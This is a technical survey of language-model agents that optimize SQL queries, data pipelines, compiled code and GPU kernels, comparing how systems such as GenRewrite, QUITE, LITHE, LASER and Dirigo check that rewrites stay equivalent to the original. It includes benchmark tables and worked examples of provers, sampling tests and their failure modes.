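In LLM-R2 and R-Bot, the model selects which of the Calcite optimizer's rules to apply and in what order. Calcite then applies them, so the model doesn't write any SQL. LLM-R2 finds earlier queries that resemble the new one and shows the model which rules helped them. *R-Bot* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also gives the model advice drawn from database manuals and Stack Overflow, and lets it revise its selection step by step.

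In one example, a query keeps only employees with `comm = 100` and groups them by `comm` and other columns. Since `comm` has the same value in every remaining row, a rule can drop it from the `GROUP BY`. At least one other column has to remain, because without any `GROUP BY`, a count over no rows returns 0 instead of an empty result. Calcite's own code tests whether a rule applies, so if Calcite's rules and their code are correct, a poor choice by the model can make the query slower but not wrong.

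The rules also limit what such an agent can do. When Fathollahzadeh and colleagues ran R-Bot on PostgreSQL, it rewrote 5% of the queries in the DSB benchmark and none of the 100 longest-running queries in the Public BI collection.

The results are also less reliable than the guarantee suggests. In *LASER*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the rewrites of several systems and compared their results with those of the original queries. The table gives the share of rewrites whose results matched. The systems in the first three rows use the model DeepSeek-R1. SQL-MCTS is a collection of slow queries that Li, Wu and colleagues generated themselves.

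| System | TPC-H | DSB | TPC-DS | Calcite | SQL-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Bot | 90% | 94% | 69% | 79% | 46% |
| LLM-R2 | 95% | 83% | 66% | 81% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1, writing freely | 86% | 86% | 72% | 89% | 86% |
| LASER-14B | 100% | 83% | 77% | 75% | 90% |

On three of the five collections, the model did better when it wrote queries freely than when it could only choose rules. Li and colleagues don't explain the failures, but faulty rules are probably not the main cause. Calcite translates each query into its internal form and then back into PostgreSQL's dialect, which can change the query's meaning or break it. Queries that timed out may also have counted as failures.

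### Writing freely, then testing and repairing

*Query Rewriting via Large Language Models* (Liu and Mozafari, 2024) describes GenRewrite, which prompts GPT-4 to rewrite a query and then look for mistakes. The model summarises both queries and tries to write small tables on which they return different results. If it finds any, it revises the rewrite and repeats the check. The database's `EXPLAIN` command, which plans a query without running it, then reveals syntax errors for the model to fix. On the 99 TPC-DS queries, 6.1% of GenRewrite's rewrites gave wrong answers, compared with 29.3% for GPT-4 without these steps.

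GenRewrite doesn't run the queries on the tables that the model generates as counterexamples, so a false counterexample can lead the model to "repair" a correct rewrite. A bounded checker could supply real counterexamples. Liu and Mozafari inspected the rewrites by hand as the final check that they were correct.

QUITE first uses a prover, SQLSolver, to compare the rewrite with the original query. If SQLSolver returns "unknown", a language model compares them instead, fixes any differences it finds, and repeats the comparison until it is confident that the queries are equivalent. If time runs out first, QUITE returns the original query.

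Song and colleagues tested QUITE on 156 DSB queries. Five of the final queries returned a different result or failed to run, compared with 11 without the prover and the model's repairs. QUITE made 59 queries at least 10% faster, about twelve for every query it broke. It broke none of the 63 queries in a second benchmark and one of the 58 in a third. The counts of broken queries come from comparing results on a single database, and a query that QUITE returned unchanged counts as correct.

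LITHE sends the model each query with several different prompts, most of which contain one piece of advice, such as reading a shared table only once. It tests the proposals on small samples of the database. Devrani describes how LITHE keeps these tests from being too easy:

- It samples rows that join with each other, so that joins don't come out empty.
- If the query looks for a value that the sample lacks, LITHE replaces it with one that the sample contains.
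- It adds rows at the boundary of a condition, such as a salary of exactly 50,000 for `salary > 50000`.

SQLSolver and QED then try to prove that the best surviving rewrite is equivalent to the original query. LITHE labels the rewrite "provable" if either succeeds and "statistical" otherwise. It then passes the rewrite to a database administrator with the label and the expected speedup.

ReSequel rewrites query templates, which it makes by replacing the constants in each query with placeholders. This reduces the 13,646 queries of one movie-database workload to 79 templates. A language model writes up to 20 variants of each template. ReSequel then fills in the constants, runs the variants on samples of the database and stores the variants that return the same results as the original. In one test on six TPC-H queries, 87 of 120 variants by Gemini 2.5 Pro passed this check. Fathollahzadeh and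 colleagues state that matching results on samples do not formally guarantee equivalence.

Reusing a variant with new constants adds a risk of its own. Suppose the shop has this template:

```
SELECT id, COUNT(order_id) FROM customers
LEFT JOIN orders ON customer_id = id
GROUP BY id HAVING COUNT(order_id) >= ###
```

A variant with a plain `JOIN` returns the same rows as the original when the constant is 1, but omits every customer without orders when it is 0. In Fathollahzadeh and colleagues' published algorithm, ReSequel compares results only when it stores a variant. For later queries, it runs the original and all stored variants on a sample and picks whichever finishes first, so it would not detect the missing customers. A prover that treats the constant as unknown would reject the variant.

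### Training the model on rewards

LASER trains small models with 8 or 14 billion parameters, which a company can run on its own machines. During training, the model writes several rewrites of a slow query, and each one earns a reward:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No recognisable SQL | −3 |
| The query does not run | −2.5 |
| The result differs from the original's | −1.5 |
| Correct but slower | between −1 and 0 |
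| Correct and faster | 3 × tanh(log(old time / new time)) |

With natural logarithms, a correct rewrite gets a reward of 1.8 if it is twice as fast and 2.9 if it is ten times as fast, while an unchanged query gets about 0. The reward favours correct answers, but it still makes large risks worthwhile. A rewrite that would be ten times as fast if correct has a higher average reward than an unchanged query as long as it is wrong less than about two thirds of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the training also compares each reward with those of the other attempts.

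Once LASER is in use, it checks a rewritten query only with `EXPLAIN`. If the database can't plan the query, the model gets the error message and tries again. This ensures that the database accepts the query, but doesn't test whether its results match the original's. On TPC-DS, training raised the share of rewrites with matching results from 46% for the untrained 14-billion-parameter model to 77%. Nearly a quarter still failed, so a company would have to add a separate equivalence check.

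### The SQL Server tool

The tool by Lee and colleagues recommends a rewrite only if QO-Verify, the checker built on SQL Server's optimizer, has proved it equivalent. The user supplies a query, a minimum improvement and a time budget. The tool then works as follows:

1. It runs the original query and sets a time limit for the rewrites. If the user wants an improvement of 50%, the limit is half the original's running time.
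2. It asks the model for a rewrite, going through a fixed series of prompts.
3. It skips hints that can't change the execution plan, and any rewrite with the same plan as an earlier one.
4. It runs QO-Verify and discards the rewrite if the result is "unknown".
5. It runs the rewrite and stops it at the time limit. If the rewrite is the fastest so far, the tool keeps it and lowers the limit to its running time.
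6. It returns to step 2 until the time budget or the prompts run out. The user can also stop it at any point and take the best rewrite so far.

Lee and colleagues demonstrate this on a query about Stack Overflow data that takes 20 seconds. They ask for an improvement of at least 50% and allow 300 seconds. The model writes five rewrites. QO-Verify fails to verify the first, second and fourth, so the tool never runs them. The third is equivalent but too slow. The fifth computes part of an aggregate before a join that would otherwise produce a huge number of rows, which cuts the running time by more than 98%, to under 0.4 seconds.

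The whole process takes 78 seconds. It makes five model calls, which take the largest share of that time, and runs rewrites twice. The faster query makes up for the 78 seconds after four runs.

The recommended rewrite returns the same answer as the original if SQL Server's rules are correct. Its speed was measured on the current data and may change as the data grow. The tool also lists the other rewrites with their verification status and lets the user choose one, but an unverified rewrite is not guaranteed to return the same answer.

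### Why repeated attempts weaken a test

An agent can often find a correct rewrite by trying again. In Liu and Mozafari's experiments, one run of GenRewrite produced correct rewrites for 70 of the 99 TPC-DS queries, and four runs together produced them for 90. But an agent that keeps trying until a rewrite passes a test is also more likely to accept one with an error the test can't detect.

In an invented example, an agent works on 1,000 queries. For 800 of them, each rewrite it proposes has an 80% chance of being correct. For the other 200, every rewrite it proposes is wrong. The test passes all correct rewrites and rejects 90% of the wrong ones. The agent stops at the first rewrite that passes.

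With one attempt per query, 640 correct rewrites pass. There are 360 wrong ones, of which 36 pass. More attempts change the totals as follows. The last column shows what happens if the agent instead uses a sound prover that can certify a quarter of the correct rewrites:

| Attempts allowed | Correct, pass the test | Wrong, pass the test | Share wrong | Certified by the prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
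| 1 | 640 | 36 | 5.3% | 160 |
| 5 | 780 | 101 | 11.5% | 538 |
| 10 | 780 | 150 | 16.1% | 714 |
| 20 | 780 | 195 | 20.0% | 791 |

After five attempts, nearly all of the 800 easier queries have an accepted rewrite, so further attempts go almost entirely to the 200 queries for which every proposed rewrite is wrong. Each wrong rewrite has a 10% chance of passing the test, so after 20 attempts, 88% of these 200 queries have an accepted rewrite that is wrong. About one in five accepted rewrites is now wrong, even though the test hasn't changed.

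The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. If the model keeps repeating a mistake that the test catches, more attempts don't make a wrong query more likely to pass. If the agent shows the model which test failed, the model may fix only that case, and the test is then less likely to catch an error in the next version.

Picking the fastest of several rewrites adds to the problem, since a faulty rewrite may be fast only because it does less work.

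LITHE's developers saw a similar effect with speed estimates. They initially advised the model to filter large tables early. According to the optimizer's estimates, this made 65 TPC-DS queries at least 1.5 times as fast, but when the developers ran the rewrites, most were slower than the originals. By choosing rewrites with good estimates, LITHE had selected cases where the estimates were wrong.

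A sound prover doesn't have this problem. It never certifies a wrong rewrite, so more attempts only increase the number of certified ones. In the example, the prover does much worse than the test after one attempt but slightly better after 20. (Real provers gain less from repetition, because they fail on some queries however the model phrases the rewrite.)

Errors in the prover itself are the exception. The agent in the example submits nearly 5,000 wrong rewrites in 20 rounds. If the prover had a rare bug that made it accept one in 10,000 of them, we would expect fewer than one wrong certificate. But a prover that ignores duplicates would accept the shop's rewrite A every time, and an agent that keeps trying would soon propose a rewrite like it. If developers used such a prover's verdicts as rewards, they might train the model to produce these rewrites.

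### The order of the checks

An agent can save time by running quick checks first, because a rewrite that fails one doesn't need the others. LITHE starts with the database's parser and the optimizer's cost estimate, then uses the samples and the two provers. If there is still no proof, it compares the two queries' results on the full database.

The best order for the checks also depends on how many rewrites each one rejects. If the checks fail independently, the expected time is lowest when the agent runs them in increasing order of running time divided by the share of rewrites rejected. Suppose a proof attempt takes 1 second and rejects 63% of rewrites, while a timed run takes 10 seconds and rejects 80%. Proving first takes 1 + 0.37 × 10 = 4.7 seconds per rewrite on average, and running first takes 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 10.2 seconds.

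This supports the order in the SQL Server tool. But if a proof takes an hour, as it typically does in Logos, each candidate takes just over an hour when the agent proves it first and about 12 minutes when the agent runs it first. An agent that relies on slow proofs should test and time its rewrites first, then prove only those worth using.

A prover also needs a time limit. When Fathollahzadeh and colleagues ran SQLSolver on ReSequel's rewrites of the Public BI queries, it took four days (5,764 minutes) and returned "unknown" for every one.

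Checks that take little compute can also discard good rewrites. When Liu and Mozafari judged speed by the optimizer's estimates instead of by running the queries, the share of queries that GenRewrite made at least twice as fast fell from 21% to 13%.

The agent should usually search for small counterexamples before running the prover. The search often takes only milliseconds, and if it finds a counterexample, the agent can skip the proof. The agent can also show the counterexample to the model, but this should not replace a later proof.

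### What to do with "unknown"

The simplest policy is to reject every unproved rewrite, as the SQL Server tool does. It needs no human attention, but it can give up most of the possible speedup, as it did for the median customer query in Narasayya and Chaudhuri's experiment.

Another option is to ask a person, as LITHE does with its "statistical" rewrites. This is practical for a few important queries but not for thousands. QUITE asks a model instead, which scales better, but the five broken DSB queries show that the model's judgment isn't a substitute for a proof.

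A company can also run both versions for a while. Users still get the original query's answer, while the system runs the rewrite in the background and compares the results. Both queries have to read the same state of the data, or an order that arrives between the two runs will look like an error. During this period, the database does more work than before and users don't get faster answers.

Matching answers give only a statistical guarantee. If n independent runs all match, we can be 95% confident that the two versions differ in fewer than about 3/n of runs. A nightly report that matches for a year could therefore still be wrong on about three nights a year. The real guarantee is weaker, because consecutive nights share most of their data, and the rare event that would make the queries return different answers, such as the first order without a customer number, may not have happened yet.

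How strong a check a rewrite needs depends on how much harm an error would do. A company might accept a well-tested rewrite for an internal dashboard, where someone can switch back to the original query, but require a proof that the queries are equivalent for invoices.

### Smaller steps and proofs from the agent

A prover may fail on a large rewrite even though it could verify each change separately. An agent can therefore submit a chain of queries, each slightly different from the one before. If every neighbouring pair is equivalent, so are the first and the last.

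Take the shop that allows only one order per customer, where rewrite A is correct. The agent can get there in three steps:

1. Replace `IN` with a join to a list of distinct customer numbers. This gives rewrite C and needs no constraint.
2. Remove `DISTINCT` from the list. The constraint means that only NULL can occur more than once in it, and NULL never matches in the join.
3. Replace the list, which now contains every row of `orders`, with the table itself.

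If the prover fails on one step, the agent can try a different version of just that step. For a prover that verifies 77.5% of single steps, three independent tries at each step would raise the success rate of a ten-step chain from 8% to 89%. Even an incomplete chain can be useful, because every query up to the first unproved step is equivalent to the original, and one of them may already be faster.

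The extra steps need more model calls, and every step must use the same definition of equivalence. If one step preserves the answer only as a set, ignoring duplicate rows, the whole chain guarantees only set equivalence. QUITE's model already plans its rewrites as a series of small changes, but Song and colleagues describe an equivalence check only between the original query and the finished candidate.

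The agent can also write the proof itself, because it made the changes. The SQL Server tool already prompts the model to explain why each rewrite should be faster, and a developer could also request an argument that the rewrite is equivalent to the original query. That informal argument could serve as the plan for a proof that a proof assistant checks, but it would not certify equivalence on its own.

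If a proof takes an hour, a rewrite that saves 20 seconds per run has to run 180 times to recover that time. Proving a template instead of a single query spreads the hour over more queries. For the movie-database workload, one proof per template would take about 79 hours, compared with more than 13,000 for one per query. Each template's proof would have to hold for every value of the constants, which would rule out variants like the one that drops customers without orders.

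The agent should store each proof together with the constraints it relies on. If someone later drops one of those constraints, for example because the shop starts to allow several orders per customer, the system can go back to the original query until the agent finds a new proof.

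## Programs beyond SQL

AI systems also speed up programs other than plain SQL queries, such as queries that call a language model, Python scripts that process data, and the low-level code that runs neural networks. As with SQL, a checker can treat a step it can't analyse as an unknown function, and it can check each rewrite separately without assuming that the system that wrote it is reliable.

### Queries that call a language model

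Some database systems let a query call a language model on each row. *iPDB* (Kumarasinghe, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a query pairs processors with motherboards and keeps the pairs that the model labels compatible.

Suppose the shop stores reviews of its orders and wants the angry ones about orders above $500:

```
SELECT r.text FROM reviews AS r
JOIN orders AS o ON r.order_id = o.order_id
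WHERE angry(r.text) AND o.price > 500
```

The function `angry` sends the text to a language model, which answers yes or no. If the shop has 10,000 reviews and 300 of them concern expensive orders, running this filter before the join takes 10,000 model calls, while joining first takes 300. Both plans return the same rows. In the formula that counts copies of a row, [angry(r.text)] is a factor that depends only on the review, so it can be placed inside or outside the sum over orders. The proof works without a definition of anger, as long as the same text gets the same answer every time.

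Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-SQL*, use an SMT solver to verify such changes. One of their queries asks how many Asian drivers competed in the 2008 Malaysian Grand Prix, and a language model judges each driver's nationality. The check works as follows:

1. It gives each of the two tables one symbolic row and treats the model as an unknown function, isAsian.
2. If the filter runs first, the joined row exists when isAsian(nationality) is true and the driver numbers match.
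3. If the join runs first, the row exists under the same two conditions in the opposite order.
4. The solver confirms that the conditions agree whatever isAsian returns.

Moving the filter reduced its input from 73 rows to 42. If the solver times out or returns "unknown", SEMA-SQL keeps the original plan.

One row per table is enough here because filters and joins process each row or pair of rows separately, but it isn't enough for steps whose result depends on several rows together. For example, a program might keep the most expensive order and then filter for angry reviews. Filtering first gives the same result if there is only one order, but a different result if there are two orders and only the cheaper one has an angry review. *Navigating Runtime Dynamism in Semantic Query Serving* (2026) therefore has separate rules for row-by-row steps, joins, and steps such as sorting and aggregation.

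Both papers assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, but real models sometimes don't. A driver who entered ten races appears ten times after a join, and if the model evaluates each copy separately, the query might keep nine and drop one. SEMA-SQL prevents this within a step by sending each distinct value to the model only once. Two runs of the query can still differ unless the system stores and reuses the model's answers.

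### Changes that only measurement can judge

Switching to a cheaper model replaces one unknown function with another. The solver can then always find a text that one function labels angry and the other doesn't, so it can't prove the change correct. Rewording the prompt or putting several reviews into one prompt has the same effect.

Changing the sorting algorithm can change the answer when a model compares the rows. *Sema* (2026) asks a model to compare rows in pairs and uses selection sort by default. If the model ranks A before B, B before C and C before A, another algorithm may return a different order.

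SEMA-SQL makes some changes of this kind without a proof. It uses a language model to replace model calls with ordinary SQL where possible. The model replaced calls asking whether a county is in the San Francisco Bay Area with a list of nine counties, which saved 57 calls. But the list has Santa Cruz where the usual nine-county definition has Napa.

*DocETL* (Shankar, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that evaluates changes by sampling. The system processes long documents, for example to find police misconduct in records hundreds of pages long. An agent might split one extraction step into two, with the first removing irrelevant passages. A language model then writes a test for the task, such as whether a summary includes every instance of misconduct in the document. DocETL runs the candidate plans on sample documents, has the model rate the outputs, and compares the best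 six plans in pairs.

These rewrites are meant to give better answers than the original, so requiring equivalence would defeat their purpose. On four tasks, the chosen plans were 21% to 80% more accurate than carefully designed baselines. Shankar and colleagues warn that the sample may not represent the full collection. If every sampled document fits into the model's context window but some others don't, the plan can fail on the full collection.

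*Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (2025) extends DocETL with rewrites that switch to another model or replace a model call with code. It selects plans by their measured accuracy and cost. On average over six workloads, it matched the next best optimizer's highest accuracy at 55% of the cost.

A small sample can also miss rare disagreements between a cheaper model and the original. A low error rate is acceptable for many uses, and a larger sample can estimate that rate well.

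The language model that judges equivalence can also be wrong. *Beyond Relational* (2025) points out that trust is circular when the same model rewrites a query and verifies the rewrite. Its own optimizer still uses a language model to judge equivalence, because two outputs can differ in wording but mean the same thing.

### Python code and user-written functions

Much data-processing code in Python does the work of a query. This loop adds up the shop's orders for each customer:

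```
total = {}
for o in orders:
    c = o["customer_id"]
    total[c] = total.get(c, 0) + o["price"]
```

A translator can turn a loop that adds up a total for each customer into a `SUM` with `GROUP BY customer_id`, because each pass adds one number to one total and the order of the passes doesn't matter. Loops that count rows or keep a maximum translate in the same way, as do most filters, joins and groupings in pandas, a widely used Python library for tables. Once the original and optimized versions are both in SQL, the usual provers and counterexample searches apply.

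Missing values make the translation risky. If a price is missing, the loop above stops with an error, whereas `SUM` skips it. When pandas groups rows, it drops those with a missing key by default, while SQL puts them in their own group. When pandas joins tables, it matches missing keys with each other, which an ordinary SQL equality join does not do. A checker that ignores these differences could certify a faulty conversion from pandas to SQL.

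Some loops have no simple SQL counterpart because each iteration depends on the one before. Suppose the shop keeps a balance of loyalty points that can't fall below zero. The changes +5, −10, +5 leave a balance of 5, but −10, +5, +5 leave 10, so no ordinary aggregate computes the balance. A checker can still treat the loop as an unknown function. If both versions give the same loop the same rows in the same order, it returns the same result, so an agent can safely optimize the code before and after it.

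The same method works for queries that call functions written by users. If the function is simple, a translator can also insert its body into the query. A function that returns a delivery fee of 0 for prices above 100 and 5 otherwise becomes

```
CASE WHEN price > 100 THEN 0 ELSE 5 END
```

A prover can then show that `fee(price) = 0` means the same as `price > 100` in a `WHERE` clause, which it couldn't do if it treated `fee` as an unknown function. SQL Server has automatically inserted many functions like `fee` into queries since its 2019 version, but not those with loops.

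Treating a function as unknown but fixed also assumes that it has no side effects and never fails. Like `RANDOM()`, a function that reads another table can return different values for the same input. PostgreSQL lets programmers label a function as immutable, meaning that its result depends only on its arguments, but does little to check the label. If a function fails on negative prices, moving it ahead of the filter that removes those rows can make a working query stop with an error.

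### Translation validation

A compiler turns source code into machine code and optimizes it on the way. Proving that a compiler never makes a mistake takes years of work, and the proof has to change whenever the compiler does. In 1998, Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman described an alternative, translation validation, which checks each output of the compiler against its input. The check doesn't depend on how the optimizer works, so the optimizer can be a language model. Checking a rewritten query against the original is the same idea.

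AI systems can already optimize compiled code, but tests are usually the only check on the result. The model in *SuperCoder* (2025) rewrites assembly code, a readable form of machine code. Its programs ran on average 1.46 times as fast as those the gcc compiler produced at a high optimization setting, and 95.0% passed the tests.

Alive2, a validator for the compiler framework LLVM, relies on an SMT solver. It unrolls each loop a fixed number of times, so a successful check doesn't cover runs with more repetitions. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Trivet, which removes this limit for some loops. Trivet writes the outline of a proof, GPT-5.5 fills in the gaps, and Lean checks the result.

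In one example, the original program divides n by a, then counts how many times it can subtract b from the result. The optimized program divides n by a × b. For n = 47, a = 2 and b = 5, the original computes 47 / 2, which rounds down to 23, and then subtracts 5 four times. The optimized program computes 47 / 10, which also gives 4 after rounding down.

The proof needs an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. If q is the number of subtractions so far, q plus x / b (rounded down) always equals n / (a × b) (rounded down). Each subtraction raises q by one and lowers x / b by one, so the sum stays the same however many times the loop repeats. When x is smaller than b, x / b rounds down to 0 and q is the answer.

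Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 LLVM optimizations, half of them wrong. It proved all 74 correct ones and refuted 73 of the 74 wrong ones. Thirty of the correct optimizations had no loops and used fixed-size integers. Alive2 proved 20 of those within two hours each, and Trivet proved all 30.

Only 28 of the 148 optimizations involved a loop, and in each case it was a single simple loop that the optimization removed. Proving the correct optimizations with loops took about half an hour on average, compared with 11 minutes for those without. Trivet handles only integers and doesn't support operations that read or write memory. Other AI-written proofs cover more complex loops. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) reports proofs for every smart contract attempted, including some with nested loops.

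### Code for graphics processors

A GPU kernel is a program that thousands of threads run at once on a graphics processor, for example to multiply matrices. Developers usually test a new kernel on random inputs and accept outputs that differ slightly from a reference program's, because rounding varies.

*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) checked 6,988 AI-written programs that contained such kernels and had passed these tests. Its tool, Dirigo, picks one number in the output and works backwards to a formula for it in each program. An SMT solver then determines whether the two formulas agree for all inputs.

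| Result | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bug found | 600 | 8.6% |
| No difference in the outputs checked | 3,341 | 47.8% |
| Out of time | 1,175 | 16.8% |
| Not supported | 1,872 | 26.8% |

Dirigo proved 1,646 programs, or 24%, correct for every number in the output. (Many of the programs are near-duplicates, so these shares describe this collection better than AI-written kernels in general.)

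One faulty kernel should add 64 numbers, but its loop stops a step early and adds only half of them. With the benchmark's random inputs, the correct and faulty sums are both strongly negative, and the next step turns them into almost exactly zero. In 400,000 sampled outputs, the largest difference was 0.0005, far below the tolerance of 0.01. The solver can choose inputs for which the sums aren't negative.

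Dirigo handles loops by fixing the size of the data. It accepts only programs whose loops and branches don't depend on the input values, so the data size determines how many times each loop runs. But a proof for one input size doesn't cover another. Checking every output can also take up to an estimated seven years for the slowest programs.

In *RACER*, Vu and Tan (2026) applied a similar method to 2,408 kernels from open-source collections. They proved 70.5% equivalent to a reference in at least one configuration and found no sign of a bug in the other configurations they tried. Their tool, Racer, rejected 20.7% without running them. They found 82 bugs, six of which cause errors smaller than the tests' tolerance. One kernel, for example, adds a small constant that it should subtract.

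Dirigo and Racer treat floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. Volta, the tool presented in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), does the same because most optimizations reorder arithmetic and change the rounding. A checker that required bit-for-bit identical outputs would reject nearly every optimized kernel.

But the programs can then differ by much more than rounding. One of Volta's examples is softmax, which divides each e^x by the sum of all of them. A common optimized version first subtracts the largest x from every x. Volta proves the two versions equivalent, and with real numbers they are. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, e^100 is too large to store and becomes infinity. Given the inputs 100 and 0, the plain version therefore divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number" for the first input, while the optimized version correctly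 returns almost exactly 1.

Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, require a kernel to match its reference exactly in 32-bit arithmetic. They gave two models 30 tasks, with up to five valid attempts at each. The models had to write a kernel and prove the match in Lean. A separate tool checked that the kernel's threads don't interfere with each other or access memory they shouldn't.

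| Model | Proved equivalent | Proved safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 |

Lean rejected one kernel because it returned −0 where the reference returns +0. Under this strict standard, a matrix multiplication kernel must also match the reference's order of additions. That rules out many of the changes that make kernels fast, though Browne and colleagues weren't trying to produce fast kernels.

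The proof treats the exponential as an unknown function, much as Lin and colleagues treat a language model. It works if both programs apply the same function to the same number. When GPT-5.6 Terra used a faster, less accurate exponential, the proof failed, as a proof would for a query rewritten to use a cheaper language model.

### Why SQL is easier to verify

The core of SQL has no unbounded loops, so a prover can represent the sum of a column as a single expression that holds for tables of any size. The prover needs an invariant or a fixed number of repetitions to handle a loop in ordinary code.

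SQL's operations also follow known algebraic laws, which a prover can apply to any query that uses them. The only law available for a call to a language model is that equal inputs give equal outputs, which is itself an assumption.

The original SQL query also states precisely what the rewrite must return. A DocETL user, by contrast, starts with a pipeline whose answers may not be good enough to serve as a standard. For some of Racer's comparisons, a language-model agent had to write the reference kernel, so someone has to check the reference too. SQL loses some of these advantages when a query uses recursion, adds floating-point numbers or calls a language model.
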